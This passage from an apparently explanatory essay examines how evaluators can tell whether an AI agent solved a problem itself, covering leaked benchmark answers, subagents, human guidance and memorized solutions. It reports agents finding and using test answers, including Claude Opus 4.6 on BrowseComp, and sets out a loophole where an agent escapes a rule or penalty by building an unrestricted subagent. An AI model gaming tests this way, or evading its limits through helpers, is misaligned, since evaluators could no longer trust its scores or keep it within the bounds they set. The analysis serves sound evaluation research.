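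The error can also go the other way. On MedQA, the agent was less accurate on questions where its search turned up a suspicious address (88.0%) than on the rest (92.8%). This is probably because hard questions lead to longer searches, which have more chances to turn up such an address, rather than because the address made the agent less accurate.

Comparing the same questions with and without the leak avoids this assumption. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, one of their tests, agents had scored no higher on the affected questions than on the others, but the rerun showed that one agent had benefited from the leak.

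In October 2026, Pang, Su and colleagues made a similar check of five open agents in *Glasseek*, using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The worst affected agent, Agents-A1, tried to reach test material in 11.2% of its runs. After the researchers closed the leaks, its accuracy on those questions dropped from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four lost 0.1 to 2.7 points. Some of the leaked material was published records of earlier agents solving the same questions, so every published run can contaminate later ones.

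Blocking a site also changes what else the agent finds. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, therefore kept the sources the same and changed only the answer they contained. Three fairly small models answered each question with no planted answer, with a source that gave the correct answer, and with the same source giving a wrong one. The source reached the model as a search result, a tool's output, a stored memory or a subagent's message. Accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. That gap combines the benefit of the correct answer with the harm from the wrong one, and the design cannot separate the two. Leaks also hid a difference in ability in this experiment. The larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points without planted answers, but the lead disappeared when both had the correct answer.

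Even without leaks, these scores would not measure the agent's own reasoning. On MedXpertQA, Tongyi Deep Research got 298 more questions right with search than without it, but only 23 questions had a leaked answer. Most of the gain presumably came from ordinary medical pages, which a research assistant can legitimately use but which contain other people's knowledge.

A leak may also make little difference to the score. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could evidently have answered most of the 60 without help. As with solvers, the evaluator has to distinguish whether the agent could have answered without help from whether it did.

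### Anthropic's review of its BrowseComp scores

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check of the logs found answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that in some cases the model had identified the test and obtained the test's answers.

With a single agent, the new check flagged three answers that the original check had missed, or 0.24% of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When one agent delegated the research to several subagents, the check flagged 11 answers, or 0.87%. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The model answered eight correctly again, and the score dropped from 86.81% to 86.57%.

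The rate with several agents is more than three times the single-agent rate, perhaps because several agents search more of the web. But the counts are small, and the single-agent figure covers only cases that the first check missed, so the true ratio may differ.

Marking an answer wrong removes credit for how the agent got it, whereas rerunning the question tests whether the agent can get it another way. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the second score would have been about 85.9%. If the goal is to credit only the agent's own reasoning, the original 11 answers should not count, even though the model found eight of them legitimately in the reruns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a lower proportion. The check also flagged 11 answers in that model's runs with several agents, but only five were still correct once the leaks were blocked.

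### Search tests need the opposite rules

BrowseComp is meant to measure searching, so an agent that looks up facts is doing what the test requires. It should neither find the test's own answers nor already know the facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, given four attempts per question and no tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. When the model could search a collection without the supporting documents, its score fell to 8.0%. More than half of the searches in the study started from a model's own guesses rather than from anything it had retrieved. Pang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions without retrieving anything.

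*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions to keep models from relying on memory. The questions depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both.

The same run can't test both an agent's search ability and its own reasoning. A search test gives the agent the live web and asks for facts it can't know without searching, so the agent succeeds by finding what someone else wrote. A test of its own reasoning can let the agent use everything it knows except a memorized solution, but the test is invalid if the agent finds a solution someone else worked out.

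*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that the main risk depends on where the agent searches. On the live web, search is part of the ability being tested, and the evaluator has to keep the tasks and answers up to date. In a company's closed document store, the main risk is that the index already contains the answers.

### Choosing a control

The theory of isolation explains why an evaluator should limit outside contact during a test, and five practical controls do so to different degrees.

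| Control | What it excludes | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | All live retrieval | Memorized solutions; files already on the machine | The agent also loses legitimate references |
| Blocked sites | Known copies of the test or solution | Forums, mirrors and new uploads | Cheap to start, but the list needs constant updating |
| Dated offline library | Everything written after the date | Solutions already in the library | Collecting, checking and indexing the documents |
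| Private problems | Published solutions to those exact problems | Published solutions to close relatives | Experts must write new problems and keep them secret |
| Log review | Nothing during the run; finds leaks afterward | Leaks that the reviewer does not recognize | Reading every log |

Han and colleagues warn that a single list of blocked sites is not enough. Some people who reposted the tests had removed the marker strings that the original publishers added to help developers recognize the data. Restricting an agent to specialist sources doesn't solve the problem either. Valyu, an agent that searches curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues give two figures for its leakage rate, 65% and 78%.

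A search engine's date filter is a poor substitute for an offline library because it often lets through information from after the cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, with the filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important later information. For 41% and 55%, respectively, at least one page revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, some showed recent headlines beside an old article, and others carried the wrong date.

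Even a search limited to unchanged pages can reveal later events, because today's search engine selects the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. An offline library therefore needs its own search program as well as stored copies of the pages.

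*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) assembled about 100,000 documents for BrowseComp questions. The collection had to contain all the evidence for each answer and enough misleading documents to make the search difficult, yet be small enough for researchers to use. To test an agent's own reasoning, an evaluator would also have to remove the solution and anything close to it.

Reviewing logs works best alongside another control. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build a solution themselves, blocks addresses that expose the answers. A second model then reads the prompt, data, reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs for signs that the agent obtained the answers anyway. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic blocked sites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every log, and had people check those it flagged. A later version of the check found three more cases.

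A reviewer who looks for one page with both the question and the answer can miss an answer spread over several pages. When Luo and Peng split the planted answer between two sources, models still benefited from it, but a detector that looked for the question and answer together did worse than chance. Commercial agents that hide their searches are even harder to review.

A private problem with no network access is usually the best choice for certifying that an agent found a solution under the model, solver or subagent boundary. Research problems often require the literature, so an offline library with a log of every document opened is a workable compromise. The library's cutoff date should be earlier than the first known solution. This won't work for the six-people problem, because the proof has been in textbooks for decades.

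An open problem has no known solution to exclude from the library, but the library may contain one that nobody has noticed, as happened with the Erdős problems for which GPT-5 found existing papers. After the agent succeeds, the evaluator should therefore search the library again for the lemmas and constructions in the agent's proof, which are much easier to look for once the proof exists.

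## Subagents, copies and human helpers

Unlike a web page, a subagent can work out something new. If an agent hands the six-people problem to a subagent and submits the proof it returns, neither has retrieved anything, and the same network may have done all the thinking, but the agent that submitted the proof did not find it. Under the subagent boundary, the subagent's work counts, but the evaluator has to say whether the credit goes to the team, to one member, or to the model they all run.

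### How agents delegate

In the simplest arrangement, many copies of a model each attempt the whole problem, and a checker picks out a successful attempt. The most basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, works roughly this way. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes independent subagents that each send proof steps to Lean and use the error messages in their next attempt.

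A coordinator can also split a problem into lemmas. For the six people, it might ask one subagent to show that Ana has at least three acquaintances or at least three strangers among the other five, and another to show that a suitable trio exists whenever she has three acquaintances. Both tasks are easy because the coordinator already had the main idea when it chose them. In research there are far more pieces. Mehr News Agency's *هوش مصنوعی گوگل معمای ۹۰ ساله ریاضی را حل کرد* reports that Google's Teamwork system used subagents 28,800 times while writing about 1.8 million lines of Lean for the Weil conjectures, which concern the number of solutions of polynomial equations over finite fields. Each agent received only the files and tools it needed for its task. Pierre Deligne had proved the result in 1974, so the team's contribution was the formalization. Google (2026) also credits Teamwork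 with solving seven open problems.

Finally, an agent can delegate the whole task, perhaps to a different and much stronger model. The agent then contributes about as much to the proof as Jones did to his chess games.

Many systems mix these arrangements. *Bolzano* (2026) describes rounds in which several provers work in parallel, a verifier decides what enters the team's shared documents, and a summarizer records the round. None of these agents had tools, such as web search or code execution, because the developers wanted to test reasoning over supplied text alone. So a team can work under almost the same limits as a bare model. The limits have to cover every member, because the BrowseComp runs suggested that a larger team may be more likely to find a leaked answer.

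### One hundred attempts and a checker

Suppose one copy of a model has a 2% chance of proving some conjecture. The probability that 100 independent copies all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so with a perfect checker the team succeeds about 87% of the time.

Both figures are true of the same model on the same problem. The team of 100 copies and a checker should solve the problem in most runs. If the winning copy had no contact with the others, it worked out its proof alone, and the other 99 copies' failures don't change that. A fresh copy still has a 2% chance of solving the problem on each attempt and would need 50 attempts on average.

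The winning copy has a weaker claim to credit when the answer is short, because a copy could guess a number or a small counterexample but not a page-long proof. A copy that picks at random from 50 possible answers also has a 2% chance of being right, and 100 such copies are just as likely to include a correct one. The evaluator should look for an argument in the winner's written reasoning before crediting it with more than luck.

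The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. Lean comes close for formal proofs, but *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that two recent agent systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims after a language model has reviewed them. Suppose a reviewer passes every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it then accepts on average two correct proofs and about one wrong one, so about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. *Bolzano* warns that a wrongly accepted lemma can spread through shared memory because later agents repeat it.

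Copies of one model are not fully independent either, since they share blind spots. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model solves every problem one time in 50, or that it always solves two problems in 100 and never solves the rest. In the second case, extra attempts solve no more problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems fall between these two cases, since it resolved two conjectures every time and others only occasionally. An evaluator therefore needs the success rate for each problem as well as the average.

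### Whether a copy is the same agent

Thousands of people can use a model at once, and if one copy proves a theorem while another drafts a cover letter, the second copy has not proved the theorem. Arguments for treating copies as one agent usually start from their shared weights, which give them the same skills and the same memorized proofs. This does make a test of one copy good evidence about the other.

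Some designers define agents without mentioning model weights. In *EULER* (2026), a system for mathematical discovery, a role consists of its permissions, its input and the output it must deliver. A single call to a model is only an event, and the designers can replace the model behind a role. This is sensible engineering, but a model that takes over the prover's role doesn't get credit for a proof that an earlier model produced.

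Shared context and memory seem closer to what matters. A copy restored from the winner's saved context can continue the work and explain each choice as well as the original could. However, shared context is not enough, because an evaluator could load the same text into a different model, which would then have read the proof without finding it. An unbroken context is not necessary either. An agent that replaces its earlier text with a summary every 50,000 tokens loses most of its context, but most people would still call it the same agent.

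When an agent hires a human freelancer to prove a lemma, the freelancer follows the agent's instructions and wants the same result, but the reasoning in the proof is the freelancer's. The remaining argument, that a coordinator and its subagents pursue one goal under one plan, therefore doesn't show that the subagents' reasoning is the coordinator's.

The first two of the three arguments combine into a workable rule for assigning credit, though none of the three settles what a copy is. A copy inherits credit for everything in its past up to the moment it split off, but not for anything other copies did afterward. If an evaluator saves the winning copy's context and restores it five times, all five restored copies have an equal claim to have found the proof. The 99 losing copies have no claim, although their weights are identical. A coordinator that received the finished proof in a message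 has no claim either.

### Knowledge that only the team has

Sometimes no single member of a group finds the solution alone. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy ship worked out their position near land. Two of them, on opposite sides of the ship, sighted landmarks and read off the bearings. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. The plotter relied on bearings taken by sailors who had no chart.

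During one of Hutchins's voyages, the ship's gyrocompass failed and the team had to correct each bearing by hand. After a few dozen calculations, its members had settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic that none of them had planned. Hutchins concluded that the team had cognitive properties that its members lacked.

Agent teams can divide knowledge even more sharply. Cogentic, a system from Google Research and Google DeepMind, proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that its coordinator assigns directions to parallel provers but may not hold mathematical opinions, guess the answer or favor a route. Some reviewers look for flaws in each draft separately, and others compare the drafts from one round to find blind spots they share. When the reviewers reject a draft, the system saves any correct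 lemmas in a permanent ledger for later agents. The designers kept the coordinator further from the mathematics than any other agent, and an examiner who questioned only the coordinator would miss the agents that worked on the proof.

The choice of examinee depends on the claim.

| Claim | Who should sit the examination | What to expect if one attempt succeeds 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| This copy found the proof | The winning copy, restored from the context it had when it finished | It can explain the proof and the route recorded in its log |
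| The model understands the proof | A fresh copy that has read the proof | It may do well, although it found nothing |
| The model can find such proofs | Many fresh copies that have not seen the proof | About two in 100 succeed |
| The team can find such proofs | The whole team, with the same number of copies and the same checker | About 87% of runs succeed |

When a coordinator has split the proof, the team may answer questions well even if no member could explain the whole proof. Cryptographers' proofs of individual knowledge address this problem for secret keys, but an evaluator of reasoning has to question the members separately. Each member should be able to defend its own lemma, and at least one should be able to explain why the lemmas together prove the theorem. If no member can explain that, the evaluator can still certify the team's result, but not that any member understands the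 whole proof.

### The subagent loophole

A rule that restricts "the agent" gives it a reason to build another agent that the rule does not cover. Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, describes an AI that must achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles. It can use a few of them to create a second AI that has no such limit. Similarly, an agent that is not allowed to search the web could launch one that is.

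Banning subagents would require a definition of them. Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it would count. The rocks might be a work of art or a slow computer. His best candidate is anything that can plan and react to events, but an AI could build a helper that avoids reacting in whatever way the definition specifies. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) tries to measure how much information processing a robot contributes to an AI's goal, on a scale from a robot that picks a door at random to one that the AI fully controls. Armstrong expected this to fail too without some further idea.

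*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), also by Armstrong, works through the loophole on a grid. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It starts eight squares from a red button, and to stop it from gaining power, its designers penalize it whenever it becomes better able to reach the red button than it was at the start. Suppose a reward at the red button loses 10% of its value for each turn of delay. From eight squares away it is worth 0.9^8, or about 0.43, and from one square away, 0.9. Walking past the red button therefore incurs a penalty based on the difference, 0.47, and if the penalty is heavy enough, the robot does better by taking a long detour.

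The robot can avoid both by building a second robot and staying where it is. The second robot takes the short route, and the penalty stays at zero because the first robot is still eight squares from the red button. This works only if the first robot gives up some control over the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, it would be one turn away from the reward, and the penalty would return. In the most extreme version, the second robot carries the first inside it and will obey it only in circumstances that never occur.

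Readers disagreed about the remedy. One said the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish subagents from people. He compared the problem to deciding how responsible a boy is for breaking a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and he suspected that a robust measure would need to include such details. The researcher Alex Turner replied that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is irrelevant. Someone else argued that the penalty would catch the creation of a subagent. Armstrong answered in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this, too, requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible.

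Responsibility matters for an own-reasoning goal because the evaluator wants to know who did the thinking. The robot avoids its penalty by giving up control of its partner, whereas an agent that lets a subagent decide how to prove a lemma loses credit for the proof. The agent keeps the credit if it dictates every step.

With a boundary, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether an unlisted program is a subagent, a tool or something else. An agent could still abuse a listed program, for example by using a Python interpreter to write and run a small model of its own. The limits on hardware and running time restrict how much such a model could add.

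### Whether delegation improves results

The most direct test of delegation found no benefit. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, stated in Lean. It compared a basic agent with two variants on a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 for each conjecture. One variant could delegate to subagents and also had a persistent memory, a to-do list and longer instructions. The other could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline. Neither variant changed accuracy, and all the runs in the comparison scored between 28% and 41%.

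With a sample of 100, the standard error of a 40% score is about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. It also measured the effect of offering delegation, which a model may not use. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both features in FrontierMath Erdős in case later models could make better use of them.

Adamczewski also ran models on the full set of 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8, using the basic agent, resolved 147. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, in which some subagents revised a shared collection of draft proofs and others ranked them, had resolved only 44 at a similar cost per success. Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used, so the comparison reflects the difference in models as much as the use of subagents.

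DeepMind's own comparison is cleaner because it kept the underlying model the same. The Decoder reports that the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus could also prove all nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved, at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This suggests that elaborate coordination did little besides lower the cost. It doesn't show how a single agent would have done, because the simple version also runs many subagents.

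Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath alone and 48% inside a DeepMind system with parallel workstreams, a record of failed proofs and compulsory reviews. Both scores date from May 2026. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review, completed that June, that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The 29-point gap may well remain after the corrections, but it reflects the whole system, including any extra computation, not just delegation. A fairer test would give a single agent the same computing budget.

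Delegation can matter simply because it saves time, even if each agent could in principle have done the whole job alone. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two results from the summer of 2026. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents, and proved that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie on the critical line, up from about 42%. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. One agent working at the same speed would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a century, if none of the work was redundant.

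### Human guidance

An evaluator can classify help from people in much the same way as retrieved text. A person may supply a goal, a method, a lemma, a repair or a choice among drafts. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that, by the autumn of 2026, AI alone had solved five of the 49 open problems in a FrontierMath collection, and people working with AI had solved another five. "People working with AI" can cover very different divisions of labor.

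In *Large orbits of p-groups on conjugacy classes* (2026), the author set the goal and devised the proof strategy before bringing in Claude, which found the general examples for one theorem and developed most of the arguments in two sections. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes an AI-written proof in which a reviewing agent found a gap. The mathematician Marc Lackenby saw that the AI's strategy was clever and that he could fill the gap himself. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports a similar case, in which DeepMind's agent Aletheia supplied the strategy and people worked out the details. For another paper, Aletheia produced all the mathematics.

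Brief guidance can still be important, like the ten-bit hint about a proof. For *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026), the first author steered a team of agents with short instructions, and the agents wrote the detailed prompts for one another. By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their own swarms a topic, papers, tools and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result.

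Even news of other people's progress can be a kind of help. Tristan Buckmaster, who had obtained related results with Levent Alpöge and AI agents, says that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes run after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent. Both statements could be true, because hearing that an approach is working can help a laboratory decide where to use 130 billion tokens, even though it reveals little about the proof.

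DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra result shows how the human role can change during one project. In some number systems, a number can factor into primes in more than one way, and a *class group* measures how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups. Cogentic proved that for one family of number systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, a part of the class group called the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2.

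Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says that Cogentic made the discovery and the later advances under the mathematician Carlo Pagano's guidance. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) says that Pagano steered the system with help from a second agent, Aletheia2. According to 新智元, Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, and then proved that the average is finite. The researchers then pushed it to find the exact value, and it did. Pagano understood enough of the argument to identify its main idea only after that.

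He turned that idea into a general method for all odd primes and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic used it for a new proof of a 1971 theorem and for the second paper's bound on a related quantity. Aletheia2 used it to improve a bound for the prime 7.

On this account, people supplied the goal of the first paper and Cogentic supplied the method. An evaluator could certify under the subagent boundary that the team found the proof, if the agents consulted only permitted literature and Pagano's messages confirm this account. "Try for the exact value" sets a goal, but a suggestion to use ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics used to complete the proof, would have supplied a central part of the method. The second paper needs a narrower certificate because Cogentic carried out the argument but started from a general method that Pagano had drawn from Cogentic's earlier proof.

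## Ruling out a memorized solution

An evaluator can remove an agent's solver, network connection and subagents, but not what the agent learned in training, which is stored in the weights it needs to run. If the agent memorized the proof about Ana, it can recite it without outside help, much as Block's machine reads from its table, and the log will contain only the agent's own text.

Evaluators have to rely on comparisons instead. They can compare the agent's work on this problem with its work on problems whose solutions it can't have seen, or estimate how well it would have done without this solution in its training data.

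### What a model may have stored

A model can hold more or less of a solution, and the less it holds, the more the agent has to do.

| What the model has stored | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | A textbook's proof about six people, word for word | Reproduce it |
| Reworded copy | The same proof about six points joined by red and blue lines | Recognize that the problems match, and translate |
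| Key idea | "Pick one person and look at the larger of the two groups" | Work through the cases |
| General method | The pigeonhole principle, learned from other problems | See that it applies here, and to what |

Reworded copies of proofs are common in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) describes how a field slowly absorbs a result as people restate it in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to related results and teach it from textbooks. He points out that AI tools train on the output of this process. The training data therefore probably contains many versions of a famous theorem's proof, and some may have hardly a sentence in common.

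### Where recall stops being the agent's own work

An agent can use general skills learned from other people and still get credit for its own reasoning, just as a mathematician can. The credit has to depend on what the agent learned, and the most sensible test seems to be whether that included the step that made the problem hard. If someone else had already taken that step for this problem and the model memorized the result, only the rest of the solution counts as the agent's own reasoning.

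By this standard, an agent that recites a proof, or translates it from a version about red and blue lines, has not found it. An agent that remembers the key idea deserves credit for completing the argument, much like one that received a ten-bit hint. An agent that learned the pigeonhole principle from puzzles about socks and drawers has done the thinking the problem called for if it notices unaided that "knows Ana" and "is a stranger to Ana" can serve as the drawers.

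Some cases fall between recalling a solution and finding one. An agent that has read the argument about 17 people and three kinds of relationship needs only to drop one kind to get the argument about six people and two kinds. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether it found the simpler proof itself, so the claim they certify should state which related solutions they allowed in the training data. One possible wording is "The training data contained no solution to this problem, or to one that differs only in its wording or numbers."

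The comparison with a trained human is fair up to a point. Familiarity helps people on tests too. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave adults in the UK and the US a trick question with a tempting wrong answer. Of those who had never seen it, 33.3% fell for it, against 13.7% of those who had, and about three-quarters of the participants had seen it before. (Some of the gap may exist because people who have met such puzzles are better at them anyway.)

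A person who studied a proof last year has usually forgotten the wording and has to rebuild part of the argument, which takes some reasoning. A model may remember the wording and not need to rebuild anything. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Most of the paper's experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, so this degree of recall is unusual for a whole book, but a two-paragraph proof that many textbooks print is much easier to retain.

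An examiner can also ask a student which courses she took and which books she read, but a model has no dependable record of where it learned something, and the leading developers do not publish their training data.

### Extractable and counterfactual memorization

Researchers mainly define memorization either by what a person can extract from the model or by how the model would have behaved without the item in its training data.

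A passage is *extractable* if the model reproduces it when given the words that came before it. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) sets out the usual formal definition, which requires that the passage and its lead-in both appear in the training data and that the model produce the passage exactly while always choosing the most probable next token. Ahmed and colleagues describe the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token stretch of known training text and checks whether it writes the other 50.

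*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls memorization the simplest explanation when a model passes such a test on known training text. But a model may also pass on a short passage because the text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They had it continue Wikipedia entries by ten tokens. It reproduced the original text for 7.54% of the entries in its training data, and for about 1.84% of comparable entries it could not have seen. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

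Proofs are probably more likely than encyclopedia entries to match existing text without having been memorized. Once a proof has established that Ana knows at least three of the others, there are few sensible ways to continue, so an agent that has worked out the argument may write much the same sentence as a textbook.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. A passage is extractable only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable unseen text and is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. A passage can meet the first condition and fail the second. For 50-token passages from books, a probability as low as 10^(−27) counted as evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. That averages about 29% per token, far higher than the model's average on unseen books, but nobody could run the model often enough to see it write the passage.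 So if an evaluator asks a model for a proof and doesn't get it, the weights may still contain some or all of it.

*Counterfactual memorization* comes closer to what an evaluator wants to know. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training item *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[M(A(S), *x*) when S contains *x*] − E[M(A(S), *x*) when S does not contain *x*]

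Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, M measures how well that model does on *x*, and E is the average over many such models. The formula gives the average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* minus that of models trained without it.

Suppose a developer trains 20 small models, ten on data that includes a page with the proof about Ana and ten on data without it, and has each attempt the six-people problem many times. If the models trained on the page succeed in 90% of attempts and the others in 20%, the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which means the models trained on the page owe most of their success to it.

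Now suppose the rest of the data contains 50 other copies of the proof. Removing one page makes no difference, so both groups succeed 90% of the time and the score is 0, even if all 20 models are reciting the proof. Zhang and colleagues defined the score this way to separate memorization of rare details from memorization of common knowledge. To use it to certify that a solution wasn't memorized, a developer would have to remove every copy of the proof at once, including reworded ones.

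Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. They measured the share of tokens that each model predicted correctly, and scored each text by the difference in that share between models that had trained on it and models that had not. A press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about stock options, one of many that a website had generated from the same template, scored 0.04. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them could not learn them.

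Researchers still use the definition, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it unchanged. But the models in the 2021 experiments had only about 112 million parameters, and no developer will train hundreds of frontier models to decide whether a proof counts as an agent's own reasoning. Evaluators therefore need substitutes that take less compute.

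### Variant problems

The easiest substitute is to change the problem so that the same reasoning still works but the memorized answer does not. For example, an evaluator could ask for a proof that among any ten people, three all know each other or four are all strangers. There are now nine people besides Ana, so she knows at least four of them or is a stranger to at least six. If she knows four, either two of them know each other, and those two and Ana all know each other, or all four are strangers to one another. If she is a stranger to six, the original result gives either three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers among them, and the three strangers make four with Ana.

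An evaluator can also ask for a proof of a false variant, such as the same result for five people. An agent that is reciting may write that Ana knows at least three of the other four or is a stranger to at least three of them, but she could know two and be a stranger to two.

This method can fail with a famous problem because the variants are also famous. The versions for five, ten and 17 people are standard exercises, so a model may have memorized those solutions too.

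The opposite error is to treat every failure on a variant as a sign of recall. Early studies encouraged this interpretation. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in grade-school word problems, and models' scores fell even when only the numbers changed. Those models are now outdated, and the drop had more than one possible cause.

An example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) shows that a result on a single problem proves little. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered a hard multiple-choice question about complex numbers. On seven altered versions with the same meaning, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and no answer twice. It may have memorized the original or guessed. On an easy question about a square root, the model got the original wrong and all seven altered versions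 right. A memorized answer to the original could not explain that result.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, provides the best recent evidence that models can fail variants of a question for reasons other than memorization. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team wrote new questions for the test and kept a family only if some model had failed the question it was based on.

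The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. Because the questions were new, a model that answered one version and missed another is very unlikely to have been reciting a memorized solution. In 73% of the wrong answers, the model had misread a picture, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

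Some of the gap arises because small error rates compound across questions. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 89% of the time. So an evaluator should expect some failures among variants of any problem, memorized or not.

It helps to make variants of new problems too, and compare how far the agent's score drops on each set. Suppose its score falls from 95% to 75% when the evaluator alters famous problems, and from 90% to 80% when the evaluator alters new ones in the same ways. Ordinary unreliability then explains about ten points of the first drop, and recall may explain the other ten. This comparison needs dozens of problems, so it gives evidence about the agent's habits rather than about one proof.

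### Problems newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody had written when its training ended. Test makers therefore choose recent problems, as *LiveBrowseComp* did for search.

The control depends on knowing when training actually ended. Developers usually announce a cutoff for the main body of text, but later stages of training can use newer material, and a company may update a model without changing its name. A test also becomes less reliable once its solutions are public, because each new model is more likely to have trained on them. A higher score from a newer model may then reflect either better reasoning or a later cutoff.

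*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used this control. It tested an agent system called Ansatz on ten research problems whose solutions had become public on October 14, 2026. The system worked offline, and its input excluded the contributors' descriptions of their solutions. This kept the system from retrieving the solutions, but the underlying models could still have recalled them if their training continued past that date.

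A recent date also doesn't show that the idea is recent. A competition last month may have included a problem that circulated on a forum ten years ago, and a new theorem may follow from an old proof with small changes. Mathematicians who wrote problems to test AI have run into the same difficulty.

### Unpublished problems and First Proof

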